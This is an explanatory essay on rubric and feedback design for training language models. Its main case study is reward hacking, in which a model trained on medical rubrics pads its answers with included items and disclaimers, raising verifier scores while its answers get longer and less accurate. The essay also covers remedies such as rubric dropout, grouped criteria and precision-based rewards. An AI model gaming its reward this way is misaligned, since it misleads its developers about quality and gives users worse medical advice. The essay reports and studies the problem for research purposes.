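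The method still depends on the designers' list of features, which here was texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Suppose a forager rejects a mushroom because it grew beside a busy road. If she has to name a listed feature and picks colour, the system swaps the other five and turns one false reason into as many as 32 training pairs.

If she can write "it grew beside a road" and her words match none of the system's six features, the system should treat all six as irrelevant. Each swapped pair then has a mirror image with the opposite label, so the pairs cancel out. The system learns nothing about roads from the swaps, but it also doesn't learn anything false about colour.

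Swapping is also harder with chatbot answers than with mushrooms, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether the warning about the water decided people's choices, a developer could move it from tap answer B to answer A. But that would also make A longer, and most of the raters had chosen A because it was short.

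## A medical rubric whose scores rose while the answers got worse

Developers can write a rubric that states in advance what a good answer needs, instead of guessing which features of an answer mattered to people. An objection that nobody thought to include then has no effect on the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) describes a serious failure of this method. At Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, the researchers trained a small language model to score well on medical rubrics. Its answers scored higher than the original model's on most questions, but judges who compared the same answers without the rubrics usually preferred the original model's. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward while moving away from what its developers wanted the reward to measure.

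### From a list of criteria to a reward

In this kind of training, every prompt has its own list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. A *verifier*, which is another language model, reads an answer and decides yes or no on each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier marks the answer as meeting the criterion and 0 if not. Some rubrics also give faults a negative weight, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault.

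*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from RubricHub, the public collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. The question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the peak age range, another a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and another the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two reward a brief or focused answer, but none requires everything in the answer to be true.

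Suppose all 16 criteria have equal weight. A short, sound answer that meets eight of them scores 8/16, or 0.5. A longer answer that meets ten scores 10/16, or 0.625, even though it contains the false claims that the elbow stops growing at age five and that the ligament disappears by age seven.

The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to the same prompt. Each update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the average here were 0.55, the update would make answers like the one with the false claims more likely.

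Adding the criterion "contains no false statements" might not be enough. If it had the same weight as the others, the sound answer would score 9/17 and the longer one 10/17. The new criterion would need more than twice the weight of each of the others for the sound answer to score higher.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' datasets, every criterion has a positive weight, so the verifier cannot deduct points because an answer is padded or false. It can only withhold points, and only if the rubric rewards answers for avoiding that fault. Criteria of this kind carry just 8.6% of the weight, and most questions have no criterion for padding.

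### The experiment

Mahmoud and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained separate versions on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics.

For each subject, the researchers trained one version with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both verifiers against a panel of three more capable models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the original model's answers, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

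The panel took no part in the training. To check whether the panel was a reasonable standard, the researchers compared it with medical and science experts who had graded other answers criterion by criterion. Each panel member agreed with the experts about as well as human experts agree with one another in similar studies.

### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

Some of the rise in reward came from verifier errors. At regular points in training, the researchers measured the share of criteria the verifier had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

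In 36% of these errors, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those same answers without it. Training closes this gap as the model learns to write such answers unaided. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, although the verifier's scores kept rising. But the test uses answers written to fit the rubric as its standard, so it cannot detect what the rubric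 leaves out.

A perfect verifier would not reveal that either. It would correctly find that the longer answer about nursemaid's elbow meets ten criteria, and give it a score of 0.625.

### When the list is incomplete

To study this second problem, the researchers compared answers from the original medical model and the one trained with the strong verifier on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair with the question's rubric and, separately, without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the judges chose the trained model when using the rubric and the original when not.

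The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

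The rubrics encouraged the model to write more. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they reward, and 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria that reward leaving something out or getting everything right, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

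Scores for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any answer without knowing more medicine. Scores on the few criteria that require correct statements also rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, so even these did not show that the answers had become less accurate overall.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics are lopsided because listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an example in which the available evidence could not settle the question. Under a rubric written by a language model, an answer that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than an honest one.

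A stronger verifier reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the best of the four trained models, the science model with the strong verifier, won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

Rubrics written by doctors can miss the decline too. On HealthBench, which uses such rubrics, the medical model's score rose from 0.21 to about 0.31. But when the panel judged the model's HealthBench answers without the rubrics, the rating for overall quality fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

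### Are the judges without a rubric right?

The three language models that preferred the original model had also applied the rubrics. No doctor or patient compared the full answers. The check against human experts showed only that these models could grade individual criteria, not that they could decide which answer was better.

Their instructions also favored the original model. They had no list of criteria for each question, but they were told to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would probably agree with that ranking, but a different instruction might have produced a smaller majority than 78.4%.

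*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) is a useful check because it used a different model, judges and prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub. Two judges then compared answers without a rubric, based on usefulness, relevance, fit to the person's circumstances and unnecessary length. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answer in 65.7% and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%.

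The researchers also graded the answers on HealthBench criteria that reflect physician consensus, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The original model scored 54.1 and the trained model scored 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this grading too, but it agreed with physicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another on a large set of answers they had labelled (0.62 against 0.65).

The two judges disagreed on science. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in 90.3% of clear results, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1.2%, apparently because DeepSeek considered the more complete answers worth their length. So the medical result is fairly solid, but the science result depends heavily on how a judge weighs completeness against focus.

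The evidence that the missing criteria caused the decline is weaker, and Mahmoud and colleagues call it correlational. When they followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the criteria for including something were also longer and contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false did not rise with the number of these criteria met, which suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it said more. But the researchers did not train another model on a more complete rubric, and they trained each version only once.

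*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive directly. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward, which has a maximum of 100, changed. Naming one more item from the checklist, without discussing it, added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone raised it by 1.1, so neither fault changed the reward more than rewording did.

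### Leaving out criteria at random

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed making the rubric less predictable. At each training step, their method randomly removes about 30% to 50% of the criteria for a prompt. It scores every answer in the group on the remaining criteria, so the comparison between answers is still fair. An answer that uses a trick to satisfy one criterion gets no credit for it when that criterion is absent.

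The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade their answers to other questions. Sonnet's score for the larger medical model trained with the full rubric peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. Late in training, Sonnet's scores averaged 28.2% for this model and 30.1% for one trained with half the criteria missing. In science, the averages were 50.4% with the full rubric and 57.4% with half the criteria missing.

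Leaving out part of the rubric slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with half of it. But leaving out 60% of the medical criteria worked worse than using them all, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

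Randomly leaving out criteria doesn't add the one that is missing. If eight of the 16 criteria about nursemaid's elbow are kept, the longer answer meets five of them on average and the sound answer meets four, so their average scores are still 0.625 and 0.5. The sound answer will score higher in some draws, but the false claims won't lower the longer answer's score in any of them.

Near-duplicate criteria are another problem. Three of the 16 criteria reward saying that the injury becomes rare in older children, so removing one leaves two that reward nearly the same statement. A version of the method that removes similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

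*RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes such methods for leaving the rubric's defects in place, and instead repairs the rubric before training begins.

### Scoring criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to calculating the reward as a sum, which lets an answer miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. Given the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the model trained on ordinary rubric scores wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which warns against burying an emergency referral in a wordy answer.

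The proposed remedy sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the 16 criteria about nursemaid's elbow form four groups of four. The sound answer meets all the criteria in two groups and scores 0.5. The longer answer completes the same two groups and meets one criterion in each of the others, so it also scores 0.5. Those two extra criteria no longer raise its score, but the remedy still doesn't penalize its false claims.

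The researchers wanted to penalize faults that no criterion mentions, so they had a language model rewrite each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. If a false statement made one of the completed groups fail, the longer answer's score would fall to 0.25.

They compared several rewards on the physicians' criteria:

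| Reward used in training | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 |
| Ordinary sum plus one new criterion | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses plus the new criterion | 43.1 |

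Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the ordinary sum, so missing criteria cannot be the whole explanation. Length cannot be the whole explanation either, because a model trained to write answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1.

But adding a criterion to the ordinary sum worked almost as well as grouping. The new criterion required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Combining it with the groups worked better than either change alone, which suggests that leaving out the criterion and summing the scores are partly separate problems.

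The comparison makes the new criterion look somewhat better than it is, because the criterion resembles the physicians' criteria that the researchers used for the test. They left it out of their proposed method for that reason. It also had between a fifth and a half as much weight as the rest of the rubric combined, far more than a typical criterion. As in the elbow example, one line about a serious fault may need a lot of weight to offset a long list of facts. The verifier also applied the criterion crudely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the original model's answers that had failed it and found 52% of the failures unwarranted.

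Failure clauses can supply missing criteria, but only for faults that the language model predicts when it writes the clauses. Rewriting the groups with these clauses introduced a 5.8-point reward penalty for an unnecessary high-risk test, for which the ordinary sum had deducted nothing. But the clauses raised the score on the physicians' criteria by only 2.3 points, less than the variation between training runs.

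No version trained with rubric rewards in this comparison matched the original model's 54.1. The reward still adds up the scores for each group, so a model can raise its total by writing enough to complete another group. Answers from the version with failure clauses were still about three times as long as the original model's.

### Requiring evidence for each point

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) began with a more basic fault, giving credit for content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a verifier had credited with meeting a particular criterion and deleted the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so for 69.8%.

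Their verifier therefore gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts. The method then adjusts the reward for the answer as a whole:

reward = min(rubric score, support) × (1 + Q) / 2

*Support* measures how well the evidence backs all the answer's claims, including those no criterion mentions. Q is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose the two false claims about the elbow reduce the longer answer's support to 0.4, and padding reduces its Q to 0.6. Its reward is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The sound answer keeps its 0.5 if its support and Q are both 1.

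The method also revises the rubric during training, but its rules forbid new requirements. It can change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", which stops a vague remark about regional differences from earning credit. It can also give more weight to criteria that the model often fails. Neither kind of revision would add the patient's location if nobody had thought of it. Fan and Yoon wrote the penalties for unsupported claims and padding into the fixed formula in advance.

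On the hard part of HealthBench, MetaRubric raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy score to 10.34, compared with 7.15 after ordinary GRPO training. With a smaller model, the score was 13.02, compared with 10.56, although a different training algorithm did slightly better, at 13.28. Removing the evidence checks from the smaller model's training lowered its score by 1.22 points, and stopping the revisions of wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. Fan and Yoon kept the padding penalty in all these tests, so its contribution is unknown. They trained each version once.

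When the researchers trained the smaller model again using only the final rubric, it scored 9.04, barely above the 8.83 it had scored without any training. They suspect the revisions help because each one responds to the mistakes the model is making at the time.

### Scoring every sentence

A more direct test of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is to add the missing penalties and train the same model again. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did this with the same original model and medical questions. Their reward, FORK, combines the usual rubric score, which they call recall, with *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary:

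reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Here β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and is unrelated to the β in the choice model. With β = 1, recall and precision count equally. If the longer answer about nursemaid's elbow has 20 sentences, ten of them correct and necessary, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.625, so it scores 0.56. If every sentence of the sound answer is correct and necessary, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so it scores 0.67.

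Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare answers without a rubric, using Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt. A model trained on the ordinary rubric score beat the original model in 10.6% of medical comparisons, while one trained with FORK beat it in 68.0%. The model trained with FORK met about as many criteria with much shorter answers. Adding the missing penalties reversed the result, which is good evidence that their absence contributed to the decline. The prompt favours accurate, concise answers, which FORK also rewards, but the model trained with FORK still beat the original when Ryu and colleagues changed the prompt.

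FORK can penalize a false or padded answer even if the rubric mentions neither fault. But it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps meet a criterion. If a parent writes that her baby has a fever, a good reply might ask how old the baby is. Unless the rubric rewards that question, FORK will count it as unnecessary and lower the score. The ordinary sum gave no points for a useful sentence missing from the rubric, but it didn't subtract any either.

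Some methods look for missing criteria while the model is training. *RARE* (2026), for example, drops criteria that every answer meets and replaces them with new ones, based on differences between answers that the rest of the rubric misses. The new criteria still come from a generator comparing answers, not from the parent or her doctor, who may not know what they object to until they have read a few answers.

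## Graders who find their criteria only while grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people change their criteria as they grade, and named this *criteria drift*. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

### How EvalGen turns thumbs into checks

The developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria from the prompt, such as a word limit, which she can edit, delete or add to. She can also grade at least five outputs before she sees any suggestions. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, some as short Python programs and others as instructions for a verifier. While EvalGen runs the checks, the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

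EvalGen compares each candidate check with her thumbs. *Coverage* is the share of her thumbs-down outputs that the check also fails, and the *false failure rate* is the share of her thumbs-up outputs that it fails. A single score combines the two:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate check that agrees best with her grades without exceeding a limit on false failures. In the researchers' own test on product descriptions, four checks chosen this way caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. On notes from medical calls, three checks caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

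To keep grading quick, the developer gives one thumb per output, not one per criterion. EvalGen therefore assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets every criterion. Suppose she gives ten thumbs-ups, three of them to excellent answers that run slightly over her word limit. A program that counts words perfectly will fail those three. Its false failure rate is 30%, so EvalGen rejects it if the limit is 20%. If she gives a thumbs-down for an unlisted reason, EvalGen credits every check that happens to fail that output with matching her grade, so in effect the software makes a forced mapping after she clicks.

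### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

Shankar and colleagues asked nine people who had built products with language models to try EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Its prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags. Participants could change the prompt, and three did.

Seven participants began with criteria, nearly all of them suggested by GPT-4, and two graded between five and ten outputs first. Both found this useful, and one discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had started from the suggestions, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

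Five of the nine graders wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad output, but EvalGen couldn't accept one until they had finished the whole process and started again. In the meantime, a grader with a new reason for rejecting an output could only press the thumbs-down.

The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them required the extracted names to be proper nouns, and at first they gave a thumbs-down to any output with even one name that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns.

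The rule about hashtags turned out to be ambiguous. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" from a tweet and sometimes wrote "Nike", and was no longer sure whether "Nike" was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another didn't want Nike extracted at all if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, while a third wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave the last two the same program, which checked for the # character and matched only the third participant's grades.

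Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, and were glad they could. But one participant twice gave a thumbs-down to an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

### Can a list be complete before grading starts?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. Graders need criteria to grade, but they discover some of them only while grading. These discoveries depend on the outputs they see, so a new model or a reworded prompt can bring out criteria that nobody needed before. The researchers doubt that more time would have let graders settle on final criteria, and compare them to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

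A study of nine people can show that criteria sometimes change during grading, but not that they always must. Most participants were working with a stranger's prompt, and all of them had less than an hour. A developer who has run the same system for a year may already have met most of its faults. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to write the fullest list they could before grading, or measure how quickly new criteria stopped appearing. If new ones became rare after 50 outputs, a list written then might be nearly complete for that model. The result is more impressive because the task was so narrow. If a list fixed in advance could work anywhere, it should work for picking three names out of a tweet, yet more than half the participants changed theirs.

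Researchers had seen something similar before language models were common. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) describe how people who sort items into categories, such as spam or travel pages, change their idea of the category as they go. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people refine an AI system's scores for patients, essays, products or job applicants. The participants also worked out their criteria gradually, while looking at scored examples, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The study extends the finding to four more tasks, though some of the same researchers ran it and each participant had only 25 minutes with the tool.

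Some preferences may be hard to capture fully in a written list of criteria, even with hindsight. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers won prizes and which jokes readers voted for. They used several algorithms to search these judgements for criteria, and estimated how much the criteria they had missed would add. They compared predictions based on the criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

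It may still be possible to put the remainder into words, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They studied the preferences of whole communities, and the shortfall tended to grow with the number of judges, so one developer's standards may be easier to write down. But their lists still fell short even though they drew on far more evidence than any designer has before grading starts.

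### Better criteria, or criteria that fit the outputs?

The criteria people find while grading may be no better than the ones they had before. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria twice. Each person first read only a prompt, such as a request for breakfast advice, and listed what a good answer needed. Then they read three models' answers and revised or added to their lists.

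The experts wrote about as many criteria in the second round as in the first, but their focus had shifted. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote about matters such as sugar limits and fibre, but not about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about that, while their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. Before seeing a finished answer, an expert may therefore more easily think of an objection like that of the employee with two contracts, who wanted the chatbot to ask first. The teachers don't fit this pattern. After reading the answers, they wrote twice as many criteria about questioning the student as they had before.

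Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real drift or closer to *overfitting*, which in machine learning means matching the examples at hand so closely that the result fails on new ones. One dietitian read a model's answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, then added a criterion that answers should give their verdict right away. She might never have thought of it if the verdict had come last. Another dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Her criterion also came from an output, but it drew on knowledge she already had and would improve any answer about weight loss.

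EvalGen's participants seem to have both found flaws in their instructions and lowered their standards. The person who wondered about "Nike" had found a real gap in the instructions. The two who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. A developer who lowers the standard for that reason often enough will end up approving whatever the model produces.

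To protect experts from this, Szymanski and colleagues recommend having them write criteria before seeing any outputs, then later slowly review what the outputs got wrong. That is sensible, but the study didn't test whether criteria from either round led to better grades. It also had no group that spent the second round thinking without reading outputs, so some of the new criteria may have come from having extra time.

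Overfitting is easier to see in *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15 practitioners who refined criteria for an AI judge over 131 evaluations. When they scored outputs one at a time, their most common change, at 37%, was to make a definition more specific. Some definitions came to fit only one article, such as one that required a summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date. The set-up encouraged this because people refined each criterion on a handful of outputs for one article and stopped when they felt satisfied.

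Some participants also changed their expected results to match the AI judge's, often after reading its explanation. One called the judge "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". That participant may well have been right, but if people adjust their answers to match the judge's, their agreement with it is no longer good evidence that the judge is right. Seeing a judge's ratings doesn't always lead people to adopt them. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts who saw a judge's ratings next to a chatbot's outputs found places where they disagreed with the ratings.

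Practice alone may not help much. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) grew more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but did not clearly become more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another.

### A chance to regrade

An "Other" option or a text box is little help to someone who doesn't yet know her reason. The employee may feel only irritation at the chatbot's first answer. If a later answer includes the question "Which contract?", she may realise what the first one lacked, but by then she has clicked "Inaccurate" and the text box has closed. If she could reopen her feedback on the first answer, she could replace the false label with her real reason.

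Old grades can mislead a learner even when the grader ends up with a sound standard. Suppose a developer grades 20 outputs with three names each. All three names are proper nouns in eight outputs, two are in another eight, and at most one is in the remaining four. She grades half of each kind while requiring "all", then relaxes her criterion to "most" and grades the rest, giving eight thumbs-downs and 12 thumbs-ups in total. A check for "most" fails only four outputs, so it appears to miss half of the bad ones. A check for "all" catches all eight but also fails four of the 12 she approved, a false failure rate of 33%. With a 20% limit on that rate, EvalGen would keep "most" but report that it performs poorly. With a 40% limit, which the researchers used in one of their tests, it would keep "all", the standard she has abandoned. If she changes the four early thumbs-downs she gave to outputs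 with two proper nouns, the check for "most" agrees with her perfectly.

Grades that people would change on a second look are probably concentrated among close calls, where errors do the most damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the recorded choices in preference pairs, then trained reward models on them. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Developers might not notice smaller amounts of damage, since reversing 10% of choices at random lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

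There is still little evidence that regrading helps. Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with a tool that helped them define and refine their categories as they worked. But consistency can conflict with accuracy, as it did when the EvalGen participant gave false thumbs-downs to stay consistent. A regrading screen that flagged every mismatch as an error could push people to defend their first impressions.

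People can also invent reasons when asked for them later. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain each choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected and told them it was the one they had picked. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Many of these preferences were probably weak. The page also didn't show the two answers side by side, so regrading should at least show the person everything she saw the first time, along with the grade she gave.

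Regrading also takes time, which a driver in traffic doesn't have and an office worker may not want to spend. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes letting people revisit their criteria after reading an AI system's report, but leaves how much effort they would accept to a future study. A developer could reduce the effort by asking for second grades only on close calls. Including a few outputs the grader hasn't seen would show whether her new criterion works on outputs other than the ones that prompted it.

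## Training models on critiques in people's own words

The employee with two part-time contracts could skip the menu and write, "You should have asked which contract I meant." That is an *open-ended critique*, feedback in a person's own words with no preset categories. It contains her real reason, but it is neither the reward that reinforcement learning needs nor the example to copy that ordinary training needs. Researchers therefore often have a model use the critique to write a better answer, then train on that answer.

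### Learning from revised answers

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this approach called imitation learning from language feedback. A model summarised Reddit posts, and paid annotators described the most important fault in each summary in their own words. The model then wrote five revisions based on each critique and chose the one that followed it best. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

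After the model was trained on 5,000 posts, judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model trained on human-written summaries and 22.5% for the model that had written the first drafts. The gap between 31.3% and 28.9% could be due to chance, but critiques were at least as useful for training as complete summaries. Adding comparisons raised the figure to 50.8%, when a reward model trained on people's choices picked the best of 64 summaries from the trained model.

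Other annotators checked whether the revisions fixed the fault named in the critique. The chosen revisions did so 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model tried to improve a summary without seeing the critique. The critiques helped, but about four in ten of the chosen revisions missed the annotator's main point. A model trained on those revisions learns from answers that the annotator would probably still have criticised.

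In 2023 the method also needed a very large model. Scheurer and colleagues asked models of different sizes to remove up to three specified words from a sentence. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for one with 6.7 billion. By 2026, researchers were training models of about the smaller size on critiques.

### Critiques in training but not in use

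Few users want to correct a model every time before it gives a good answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (February 2026), Song, Chen and colleagues therefore compared two methods that use critiques only during training, and measured how good the model's first answer was without a critique.

In the first, *self-distillation*, the model answers a question, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then changes how likely the model is to give the revised answer to the original question, without the critique or the first attempt in front of it. The size and direction of the change depend on the revised answer's *advantage*:

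advantage = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts at a puzzle are correct, so their average reward is 0.25, and critiques turn the other six into correct answers. Subtracting that average from each revision's reward gives an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training makes all six revisions more likely. GRPO, the standard method described earlier, would normally subtract the average reward of the revisions themselves. That average is 1, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the critiques, even though every revision was correct.

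The model wrote the revisions with help that it won't have later, so in theory training should weight each revision by how likely the model was to write it unaided. These weights can become extreme over a long answer, and they made training unstable. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving them out and accepting a small bias.

The second method, *feedback modeling*, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, word by word, as an extra task:

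objective = total reward of the attempts − λ × error in predicting the critiques

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the extra task counts. Predicting critiques is most useful when nearly every attempt fails. Before training, the model solved 0.1% of one set of puzzles, so a learner relying on rewards would get about one success in a thousand attempts, while each failure could come with a critique. A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers when in use, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

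### What the critiques achieved

Song and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to write all the critiques. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, a model about a thirtieth of its size. They compared their two methods with three others: GRPO on first answers alone; GRPO on both attempts, with the critique in between; and Feedback Descent, which improves a text through repeated comparisons and critiques without changing the model.

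The logic puzzles included Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying. The researchers also tested competition mathematics and creative writing. The scores below are for first answers, given without a critique. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and writing scores are on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, first answers | GRPO, both attempts | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
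|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Both new methods beat all the others on every test in the table, by a wide margin on two of the puzzles and by much less in mathematics. GRPO on both attempts also used critiques, but on most tests it mainly taught the model to revise. Except on Binary Matrix, the model's first answers were little better than those of a model trained without critiques.

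The content of the critiques mattered too. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained with reinforcement learning, on the 29% of training questions it had failed in all four attempts. The model corrected its answers to 7% of these questions when told that they were incorrect, and did no better when also given the correct final answer. With a step-by-step critique, it corrected 55%.

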